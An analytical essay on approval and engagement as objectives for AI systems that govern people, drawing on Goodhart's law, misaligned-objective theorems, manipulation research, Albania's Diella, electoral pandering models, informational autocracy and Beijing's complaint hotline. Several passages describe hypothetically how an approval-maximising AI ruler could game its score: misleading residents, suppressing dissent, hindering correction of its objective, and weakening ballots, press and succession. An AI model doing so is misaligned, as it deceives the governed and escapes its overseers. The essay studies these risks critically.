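# Approval and engagement as goals for AI systems that govern people

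## Why approval is an imperfect measure of good government

Approval and engagement are two common measures of whether people are content with whoever serves or governs them. Voters re-elect a government or vote it out, residents rate a city office after making a complaint, and users press a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer or keep scrolling. Developers already train AI systems on such signals, and some researchers have proposed human approval as a goal for much more capable systems. There are no reports of an AI system governing a society on that basis, but researchers can study related cases: elected governments, a complaint hotline, social media feeds, chatbots, and experiments in which AI models make policy.

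Suppose a city hands its daily administration to an AI system. The system sets bus timetables, allocates housing repairs and decides which public notices residents see. Once a month a survey firm asks residents whether they approve of how the city is run. The system's developers built it to raise the share who answer yes.

The arrangement has advantages. Residents know things about their own street that no planner knows. The score arrives every month, whereas elections are held every few years. Any other index of the city's success would give considerable power to whoever designed it. Whether the arrangement would also produce good government depends on what else can change the score.

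Here, a governing system is any person, institution or AI system whose decisions set rules, allocate resources or control information for a population. Approval is a favourable judgement that people express, by vote, survey, rating or thumbs-up. Engagement is behaviour that shows attention, such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits, and people can engage heavily with an office they dislike. Welfare is how well people's lives actually go, whatever they say or click. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers make a system maximise in place of what they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI system misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that standard, a city system that maximises approval is misaligned from the start, though the resulting harm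 could be large or small.

Developers would usually build such a system with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is trained over many rounds to favour the actions that earn the most reward. When the reward has to come from people, asking them about every action would take far too long, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Each step adds some error, because the reward model only estimates the raters' preferences, the raters are only a sample of the population, and the population's approval is only a proxy for its welfare.

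### Ways to raise the score

The city system can raise its monthly number by several routes.

- It can serve people better. The buses run on time, and residents say so.
- It can mislead them, by announcing repairs that never took place, or by telling each resident what that resident would like to hear. In chatbots researchers call the latter habit sycophancy.
- It can change what they want. Residents who have learned to expect little are easier to please.
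- It can change who is heard or counted. Suppression of dissent covers anything that stops people from expressing disapproval, or stops others from hearing or counting it.
- It can shift benefits to the moment of measurement. A rebate reaches every household in survey week, and the money comes out of the upkeep of a bridge that will fail in six years.

Better service raises both approval and welfare. Other ways of raising approval can leave welfare unchanged or reduce it, and a system that maximises approval has no reason to avoid them unless they are harder than improving service. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly on its stated reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

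A small worked example shows how the choice between routes turns on cost. The city has ten units of effort a month to split between services, s, and messaging, m, so s + m = 10. Welfare is 20√s. The square root means that each further unit of service adds less than the one before, as happens when the crews have already mended the worst roads. Approval is 20√s + km: residents notice the services, but they respond to the messaging too, and k is the number of approval points that one unit of messaging buys. Messaging does nothing for welfare. (Both quantities are index numbers, not percentages.)

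With k = 2, the system puts all its effort into services, and welfare and approval both come to 63.2. Even when nine and a half units already go to services, a little more service still adds over three points of approval per unit, while messaging adds only two. With k = 5, the system moves effort into messaging until a little more service also adds five points of approval per unit, which happens at s = 4. Approval rises to 40 + 30 = 70, but welfare falls to 40.

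| Approval bought per unit of messaging (k) | Services (s) | Messaging (m) | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 65 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 92.5 | 25 |

Every row has the same objective and differs only in k, the persuasive power of a unit of messaging. When k is below √10, or about 3.2, approval and welfare agree perfectly, so an auditor checking them every month might reasonably conclude that the measure was sound. Above that value they diverge, but anyone watching only the approval column still sees steady improvement.

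The example is crude, and its simplifications can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Real messaging is sometimes informative, and a resident who learns that a free clinic exists is better off. Residents also learn to discount boasts, which lowers k over time. But how fast they learn depends on whether they can compare the boasts with other information, and a governing system that controls the notices has some influence over that.

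Suppression can raise measured approval by removing critics from the count. Suppose 60 of 100 residents approve, and 20 of the 40 critics then drop out of the survey, perhaps because they moved away, lost eligibility or grew afraid to answer. Approval rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, though nobody has changed their mind. With all 100 residents still answering, the system would have had to win over 15 critics to reach 75%. If the 20 who dropped out had instead mirrored the whole city, approval would have stayed at 60%, or 48 out of 80.

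### Goodhart's law in four variants

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with having the idea first. Campbell's version, which fits government even better, is that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

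*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that share the name Goodhart's law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and who therefore favours states of the world in which the metric is high.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the metric equals the goal plus noise. If the city ranks a hundred district managers by approval and promotes the one at the top, she is probably good at the job, but she has probably also been lucky, with a mild winter or a favorable survey sample. If skill and luck follow bell curves of equal width, the best guess is that half of her lead is luck, so a manager who scores 20 points above average is about 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric. It is usually mild, in that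 promoting by score still beats promoting at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when it stops being mild. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scorers. A war scare or a successful hoax that adds forty points of approval overnight would be such an error.

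Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which anyone checked its relationship to the goal. For example, approval might go with good services throughout the range from 35 to 65%, but the most likely explanation for a score of 98% may be fear. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of the problem. The regulator's model may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases, or the process behind the numbers may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

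In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In public schools, for example, results on two tests may be correlated until teachers drill general test technique, which weakens the correlation. More crudely, a teacher can alter the grades, which changes the number but not what students have learned. Messaging in the city example is similar to altering the grades. The mistake can also be innocent. A city might see that approval is higher where offices answer letters quickly, order instant automatic replies everywhere, and then find that approval had really depended on offices having enough staff. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that reward models can make the same error, for example by treating an answer's length as a sign of its quality.

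Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty tied the number of dead cobras to something the breeders already wanted, and they found a way to raise that number that the authorities had not anticipated. Similarly, a district manager who learns which households a survey firm will call can repair their road first to raise the approval score. An AI administrator is in the same position with its developers as the breeders were with the authorities, except that the score may be the only thing it has a stake in.

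The variants overlap in practice but need different remedies. A statistician can correct for luck by shrinking every score towards the average, but this kind of correction does not help against a manager who has the list of telephone numbers.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model that has no noise or cheating but still produces a bad result. In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely, and each has a minimum value. The human gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot measures those J attributes perfectly and keeps increasing the objective towards its highest attainable value. It has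 no other connection to what the human cares about.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could raise its score by trading a little of it for more of an attribute the objective includes.

That need not be a disaster if the floors are high, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually leave the human below it, whichever attributes the objective mentions, if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than the chosen level (formally, the set of feasible states above any utility level is compact). Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the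 guarantee fails without the compactness condition, so the result is an exact characterisation. Diminishing returns in each attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the compactness condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible split is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more work and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. If no value can fall below zero, a feed optimized for only those two ends with about 7.1 of each, none of the others,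 and a total of 14.1. In the run they plot, utility rises at first and only later levels off and falls, so a pilot scheme would have looked like a success.

For the city, the analogue of community well-being is whatever residents do not have in mind when they answer the survey, such as the solvency of a pension fund in thirty years, the independence of the courts, or the interests of children. An approval score gives these things weight only to the extent that residents think of them. The theorem applies imperfectly to a city because it concerns one person with a fixed set of preferences, rather than many people who disagree. It also describes a system that optimises indefinitely, with no law, budget or opposition to stop it.

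Two remedies work in the model. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute the objective omits exactly as it was, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is difficult because there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either issue a new objective, made up of the attributes that matter most at that point, or switch the robot off. This guarantees improvement if the robot never wastes resources and moves slowly compared with the human's checks. Combining the two remedies, with the objective built each time from the attributes that matter most and least, converges on the best feasible state.

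Elections and budgets give people some ability to change a human government's objectives. For changing a robot's objective, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the condition that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to do so. An AI system that decides which notices residents read, and perhaps who answers the approval survey, is unusually well placed to hinder it.

### When influence becomes manipulation

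Every government influences the people who judge it, and much of that influence is harmless. Manipulation is influence that covertly changes people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, bypasses their judgement and serves the influencer's objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it. The paper sets out four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on a single definition.

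The axis of incentives concerns whether a system has an influence incentive, meaning that it scores higher by changing the people who judge it. One way to check is to diagram the causal paths from the system's decisions to its reward. The incentive exists if any path runs through a person's beliefs or preferences. One might hope to remove that path from a system that counts clicks, but not from one scored on approval, because approval is itself a judgment in people's heads. Carroll and colleagues write that the incentive is stronger when a system can influence people with little effort and has a long time to do it, and a governing system would have plenty of both advantages. They also stress that a system may have the incentive without ever acting on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. Formal models of preference change, developed mostly for recommender systems, make this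 analysis precise.

Including intent in a definition of manipulation separates accidents from patterns. Without it, a system that misleads someone once, at random, while trying things out counts as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective, and they make no claim about minds or moral status. A practical test would be to block one channel of influence and see whether the system finds another. However, researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, which makes a definition that depends on it hard to apply.

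Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, in which people know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it, and from coercion, in which they know about it but do not assent. Suppose a city system is trying to get residents to accept a congestion charge. It can publish the traffic figures and argue the case, threaten to withdraw parking permits from objectors, or quietly reorder the public notices so that hardly anyone sees the complaints. Only the reordering is covert. It is hard to decide how much ignorance makes influence covert, though, since most residents would not understand how the system chooses notices even if it published the method.

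Harm is the most contested of the four. The obvious test is whether people would have been better off without the influence, but applying it means estimating how they would have changed anyway, which involves many value judgements. For example, if residents would otherwise have drifted towards more extreme politics, it is a value judgement whether the system that prevented this harmed them. Some writers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but that definition would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because its purpose is to change what pupils believe. Changing the default on organ donor forms from opting in to opting out greatly raises registrations, partly through inertia, and reasonable people disagree on whether this wrongs anyone.

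Incentives and covertness seem the most usable of the four for judging a governing system, because an outsider can examine what the system's reward depends on, and can demand disclosure, before anyone has agreed on what counts as harm.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella, an avatar in traditional Albanian dress, is the system that comes closest to government, at least by title. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a place in his cabinet as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

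In February 2026, Shehu found that Diella was still a virtual assistant working within set limits, and an IT expert told her that no public evidence showed it making decisions autonomously. In September 2026 the head of the public procurement agency said the tendering project was still in development, with the technical specifications barely drafted, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The help desk has advanced. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that users can now start any of 19 e-Albania services with a spoken request, and Diella finds the service and helps fill in the forms. In November 2026 the government had the avatar present a reform of centralised procurement by video, using a script that described the overhaul of public purchasing as a task entrusted to it.

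It is unsettled who is responsible for Diella. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that a decree of 19 September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. But ABC Color reports that the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

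The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella, is under criminal investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the contracts under suspicion do not include Diella's own development. As of August 2026, prosecutors had indicted none of the accused. ABC Color reports that nothing so far suggests anyone used Diella's platform for the alleged irregularities. The case is relevant to who controls an AI system in office, but it offers no evidence about how a system behaves when its goal is approval, because Diella does not govern and no public account describes it as maximising a score.

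24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes the figures on Diella's performance from the November video: more than 3 million interactions since January 2025, over 160,000 documents issued with its help, and about 20,000 interactions a day in the newest version. The document count records work done, but the interaction counts measure engagement, which rises when the portal is useful and also when confused users have to repeat their questions.

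## Governments that depend on approval

Human rulers provide the best evidence on what happens when a governing system needs people's approval. Elected leaders need it at elections, and many autocrats need it too, because a popular ruler can spend less on police. Both can win approval by governing well, but like the imaginary city system, they can also win it by misleading people, silencing critics or putting popular spending ahead of useful spending. Researchers have measured some of the results.

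### Disaster relief and preparedness

Natural disasters are a good way to test what voters reward, because floods and earthquakes strike regardless of who is in office. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties, counted over the three years before each election, with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. Its regressions compare each county with itself across elections and remove the national swing, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods does not distort the result.

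When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it funded shared work such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how the damage counties suffered varied with the preparedness spending they had received over the previous two election cycles. A 1% rise in spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, while preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles. An extra $6.7 million therefore prevented about $49.4 million of damage in a single cycle, or $7.37 per dollar. Assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, they put the total value of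 a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

The $15 figure is rough. Given the standard error, the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, so even the low estimate exceeds the spending. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project will return less if governments fund the most urgent work first.

Federal spending was in line with how people voted. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, but no more preparedness money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle, $291 million in all, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. Votes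 were probably not the only cause of the imbalance, since federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the turn towards relief came partly from public criticism of how the government had treated victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

Voters did not just reward whatever happened last, though the paper's title calls them myopic. Relief earned about as much credit over three years as in the final year alone. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term.

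### What voters want and what they hear about

Voters may withhold credit for preparedness because they do not want it, do not know how well it works, or never hear about it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested the effect of information by asking each of 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Respondents given no extra information gave preparedness $44.4 million on average. A randomly chosen group first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and they gave preparedness $5.25 million more, or about 12%. A reminder that the government can pay for relief had almost no effect, and people who had lived through disasters did not favor preparedness more than anyone else.

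So information helps, but ignorance of the benefits cannot explain most of the imbalance. Respondents given no extra information already wanted over 40% of the money to go to preparedness, but the actual federal share from 1985 to 2010 was 3%, according to Bechtel's university, WashU.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Prevention was also the more popular choice among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Respondents then judged hypothetical governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The electoral benefit of spending more on prevention was 3.3 times that of spending more on relief.

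People may be more generous in surveys than when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums, called by legislatures between 1990 and 2022, that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general over a similar period. This is useful evidence, but the cases are few and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) overstates the findings when it says that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention, because the candidates in the study were imaginary and the real votes were on ballot measures.

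These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, whereas voters in the county data had only what they happened to know, and prevented floods don't make the news. Politicians may make this worse. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. But the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the same work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators were more willing to fund relief. Legislators who think nobody cares about flood defences have little reason to publicise them, which gives voters little chance to show that they care.

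An approval score also misses benefits that people do not notice. An AI ruler in charge of public notices could make people more aware of these benefits, for example by explaining what the flood defences do. But it could also advertise flood defences it had not built, and most residents would not find out until the next flood.

### Why leaders pander

A leader panders when she chooses a policy because voters think it is best, even though she has information that another would serve them better. Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren, who was running for re-election as governor of California in 1950 when he proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they were not a Communist. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff, and his later writings show that he expected the law to be ineffective.

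The standard model comes from *Leadership and Pandering* (2001) by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts. Leaders in the model care about both good policy and re-election. Some are experts who always know which policy is right, and the rest have good but imperfect information. Voters don't know which kind of leader they have, so they try to infer it from her decisions and from any results they see before the election.

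Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time, and a leader who is not an expert has information that is right 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the unpopular policy is right in 40, and her information points to it in 36 of them. It also wrongly points to the unpopular policy in 6 of the other 60. So when her information points to the unpopular policy, that policy is right in 36 cases out of 42, or 86%. Voters who knew this would want her to choose the unpopular policy.

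But voters see only the choice. If all leaders followed their information, experts would choose the popular policy 60 times in 100 and non-experts 58 times. An unpopular choice is therefore weak evidence that the leader is not an expert, but it is enough to decide the vote if the challenger looks about as good as the incumbent. Voters then re-elect a leader who made the popular choice unless it has proved wrong, and re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if it has proved right. In later work that Snyder describes, Shotts and Scott Ashworth call this an "asymmetric burden of proof".

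The table gives the chance of re-election for a leader whose information favours the unpopular policy.

| Chance that voters learn the result before the vote | Re-elected if she chooses the popular policy | Re-elected if she follows her information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 79% | 21% |
| 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 36% | 64% |
| 100% | 14% | 86% |

A leader who cares only about holding office will pander unless voters have more than a 7/12 chance (about 58%) of learning the result in time. If she cares half as much about being right as about winning, the threshold falls to 37.5%.

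Below the threshold, voters who understood the leader's incentives would not keep to the same rule. If every non-expert pandered, only experts would ever make an unpopular choice, so voters would start to reward unpopular choices. In the extreme case where results never arrive in time, non-experts pander just often enough to make the popular choice 60 times in 100, as experts do. In this example, they pander in one out of every 21 cases where their information favours the unpopular policy. Serious pandering here therefore requires voters who apply the rule without thinking about the leader's incentives, as many real voters may.

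Pandering can be much worse when voters doubt a leader's motives rather than her knowledge. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole assume that all leaders know the right policy but only some share the public's aims. A leader who shares them may still avoid the right policy when it is unpopular, because choosing it would make her look like one who does not. If leaders value office enough, both kinds always choose the popular policy, so voters cannot tell them apart. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials such as judges should make some decisions, especially technical ones where the public is poorly informed and results are slow to appear.

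Hardly any policy shows its results within a month, so the city system's monthly survey is less of an advantage over elections than it seemed. Unless the developers also reward the system for results that appear years later, it is always near the top of the table.

Some evidence suggests that real leaders respond to these incentives. Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. As Newswise reports, presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. A president with a large lead can safely lose some support, and one who is far behind may need to take risks. A system rewarded for every additional point of approval still gains from the next point, however large its lead.

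Press coverage usually reduces pandering, because voters find out more about whether a policy worked. But Ashworth and Shotts show that even unbiased journalists can make pandering worse if they sometimes err. A leader may drop a sound but unpopular policy because she fears that the press will wrongly condemn it. If the press criticises only glaring mistakes, she can sometimes have more freedom to choose such a policy.

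Competition between candidates can also have the opposite effect. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) models two candidates who each have private evidence about the best policy, and finds that they are tempted to overreact to it. Suppose voters expect the best level of some tax to be 0, and each candidate's evidence deserves as much weight as that expectation. If the evidence points to 8 for one candidate and 12 for the other, their honest proposals would be 4 and 6. A voter who can work out both pieces of evidence from the proposals should average 0, 8 and 12, which gives about 6.7. The voter would then prefer the more extreme proposal, 6, because it is closer to that average, so each candidate has a reason to exaggerate.

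Sharing a decision among several politicians does not remove the problem either. In *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, legislators deliberate in private before choosing a policy, and under certain conditions they misrepresent their evidence to persuade colleagues to choose the popular option.

### Staying popular without governing well

Leaders who pander at least give people the policies they asked for, while other rulers seek approval by giving people a false picture of how the country is doing. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators rely less on terror than their predecessors did and more on convincing the public that they are competent. Such rulers hold elections, conceal much of their violence, and talk about economic performance rather than ideology.

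In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small, informed elite knows which, but the public must judge from its own living standards, state propaganda, and whatever the elite says in independent media. If people decide the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censoring the media, buying the elite's silence, or police to put down a revolt. Taxes fund all of this, and higher taxes lower the living standards by which people judge him.

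*How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), an earlier version of the theory, explains how these tools interact. Censorship and buying off the elite are substitutes, since either keeps bad news from the public. Either one also makes propaganda more effective, because nobody contradicts it. An incompetent ruler can survive this way as long as no economic shock is too large, and his reputation may improve with time. An honest, anonymous poll can therefore show sincere, widespread approval of a bad ruler.

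The ruler's costs limit him. An AI system that could write persuasive messages for each citizen at almost no cost would reduce the need to raise taxes for propaganda. Experiments in which language models compete for votes give some evidence of how persuasive such messages might be. The informed elite might also shrink if the system held the economic data and did most of the analysis, because fewer people would know enough to contradict the AI.

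### Making dissent costly

A ruler can also keep people from showing disapproval. Tirole (2019) describes how a state could do this without much violence in *Digital Dystopia*, which he calls an exercise in social science fiction. The state would publish a rating of each citizen that combines political loyalty with ordinary reliability, such as paying debts and keeping promises. People would care about their rating because others would use it to decide whom to trust.

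Suppose that 20 in every 100 people are unreliable and 10 are dissidents, and that dissidents are equally common among reliable and unreliable people. A blacklist of everyone who is unreliable, a dissident or both would contain 28 people. A landlord with no interest in politics would still have good reason to avoid them, because 20 of the 28, or 71%, are unreliable. The eight reliable dissidents would lose flats and jobs without the state arresting anyone, and others would learn to keep quiet.

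The scheme works best among strangers. Neighbours and old colleagues already know that a dissident pays her debts, so they learn little from the rating. The scheme also fails if a private company can publish a competing list of only the 20 unreliable people, which would be more useful to landlords, so the state must prevent independent ratings. It must also let people know that politics counts towards the score, or nobody would change their behaviour, but hide how much of any one person's score comes from politics. Tirole finds that only a sufficiently autocratic state would choose to combine politics and reliability, because doing so makes the rating less informative about reliability.

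Tirole then adds people's contacts to the rating. If knowing a dissident lowers a person's score, her friends have a reason to drop her, which increases the pressure to conform and destroys valuable friendships. Facial recognition and data from social networks make it much cheaper for a state to find out who knows whom. Tirole also applies the model to democracies. A private platform can "rate" politicians by choosing which facts about them to publish, and officials who want re-election may then do it favours, such as enforcing competition law less strictly. An AI system that controls what voters read could put the same pressure on the politicians who are supposed to supervise it.

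Tirole's paper is theoretical, but *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides evidence on one of its technologies, facial-recognition AI. The study combined records of unrest across China with records of government contracts for the technology. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest in their area. To see whether it reduced later protest, the study used the weather, since people are more likely to protest when it is pleasant to be outdoors. Such weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including for private customers.

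Using the weather helps rule out the possibility that officials bought cameras just as unrest was about to fade. It does not show whether the cameras had their effect through arrests, fear or better policing, and places that bought more cameras may also have strengthened their police in other ways. People may protest less without being more content, but a governing system that counted protests as disapproval would still score the drop in protests as a success.

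### What approval does well

None of this makes a ruler who can ignore public opinion a better choice. Voters can improve government even if they know too little about policy to judge it in advance, provided they can see results and replace the leader. Suppose that half of all available leaders make the right decision 90% of the time and half make it 50% of the time. Voters see the result of one decision per term, keep a leader who was right, and replace one who was wrong with someone picked at random. The chance that the leader in office is from the better half rises from 50% to 60% after the first vote, to 67% after the second, and eventually to about 83%.

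Approval also gives governments information. Healy and Malhotra point out that voters can reasonably reward a government for helping people in trouble, and they cite work by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess showing that Indian politicians respond more strongly to crises where the media are more active. Satisfaction scores, such as those from Beijing's complaint hotline, give planners local knowledge they lack.

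Leaders who need votes do not always pander. In the model of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, a leader can sometimes improve her chances of winning by making an unpopular choice in the public interest. This is more likely when the effects of that choice will be known before the vote, as in the lower rows of the table.

### Which checks block which route

Democracies have institutions that make false approval harder to get. Each one hinders particular ways of getting it, and an AI ruler could weaken all of these institutions.

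| Check | What it makes harder | How an AI ruler could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Punishing critics or paying for votes, since nobody can verify how one person voted | Inferring each person's vote from messages, movements and contacts |
| Free press | False claims about results, and pandering on policies whose results reporters can check in time | Deciding what people see, or withholding the data that reporters need |
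| Rivals | Hiding failures, since someone gains by exposing them and can take over | Running services in ways that no other person or system could take over |
| Fixed terms | Postponing the vote until the ruler is popular | Ensuring that its replacement is a copy, or a system trained on the same score |

A drawback of fixed terms is that a ruler who knows the date of the vote can time benefits to arrive just before it. Term limits free a leader from the need to pander in her last term, but they also remove her electoral reason to perform well.

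Human rulers have tried to weaken all four checks, but they have usually needed many people to help, such as police to follow critics, editors to drop stories, and officials to miscount votes. Some of those people refuse or reveal what they were asked to do. If software did the same work, fewer people would be able to refuse or reveal it, which is perhaps the largest difference between human and AI rulers that seek approval.

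The checks do much less to encourage governments to provide benefits that nobody notices. The United States had a secret ballot, a free press, rival parties and fixed terms throughout the years that Healy and Malhotra studied, but presidents still gained no votes by preparing for floods.

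## Beijing's complaint hotline and its satisfaction scores

Beijing already uses a score much like the imaginary city's monthly survey to run part of its daily administration. Residents who want someone to mend a street light or quieten a building site can contact 12345, a hotline for non-emergency complaints, questions and requests. In 2019 the city launched a reform called Jiesu Jiban, or "swift response to public complaints". Staff now call residents back to ask whether they are satisfied, and the city uses the answers to rank its local offices, called streets and townships, which are the lowest tier of government.

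Beijing's officials do not face competitive elections. *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) gives two reasons why their superiors still want callers to be content. Unresolved grievances can turn into unrest, and senior officials learn from complaints what their subordinates are doing. An informational autocrat, who relies on seeming competent, would have similar reasons.

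### One complaint, from call to ranking

*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, by Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, follows a real complaint through the city's software. The paper changes the names, dates and times but keeps the intervals between events. A man it calls Mr Wang rang at 10:02 one morning to report rubbish dumped at a factory gate. The operator chose a category for the problem, and the software displayed the relevant waste regulations. The case went to the district and then to the town responsible, where it appeared on officials' screens at 10:07. The officials accepted it at 10:11. The next day they inspected the site, and village staff cleared the rubbish and began to watch the spot more closely.

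In a recorded phone call about the outcome, Mr Wang said he was satisfied and, five seconds later, that he was very satisfied. One hotline employee checked the recording and the town's report. Another then called him and asked, from a script, whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem, and how satisfied he was.

Most cases have a seven-day deadline. Problems with water, electricity, gas or heating must be fixed within 24 hours, and the most urgent incidents require a visit and a report within two hours. Cases that involve several departments get 15 days, or 30 if they are especially complicated.

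Each month the city's party secretary names the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked local offices. A low rank reflects badly on the district above, so district leaders pass the pressure down. One street's party secretary had to explain his position in six interviews within a week. Hotline staff told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that offices are often only decimal points apart, so a few answers can move an office many places. The agency that runs the hotline also evaluates local officials, which affects their chances of promotion.

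### What goes into the score

According to Zhang and colleagues, an office's monthly score is the average of three percentages: the callers who say it responded, who say it solved the problem, and who say they are satisfied. An office therefore gains as much from ten more callers saying they are satisfied as from ten more solved problems. Suppose one office responds to every caller, solves half of the problems and satisfies 90% of callers. Another responds to 85%, solves 80% and satisfies 75%. Both score 80, although the second solved 30 more problems in every hundred. There is a case for this weighting, since a local office may lack the money or authority to fix something and still treat the caller well.

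The weights have not always been equal. In 2021 a member of the hotline's staff told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that in cases related to the pandemic, a timely response counted for 40% of the evaluation and satisfaction for 20%, which leaves 40% for resolution. In ordinary cases a timely response counted for 20%, but the interview does not include a breakdown of the other 80%.

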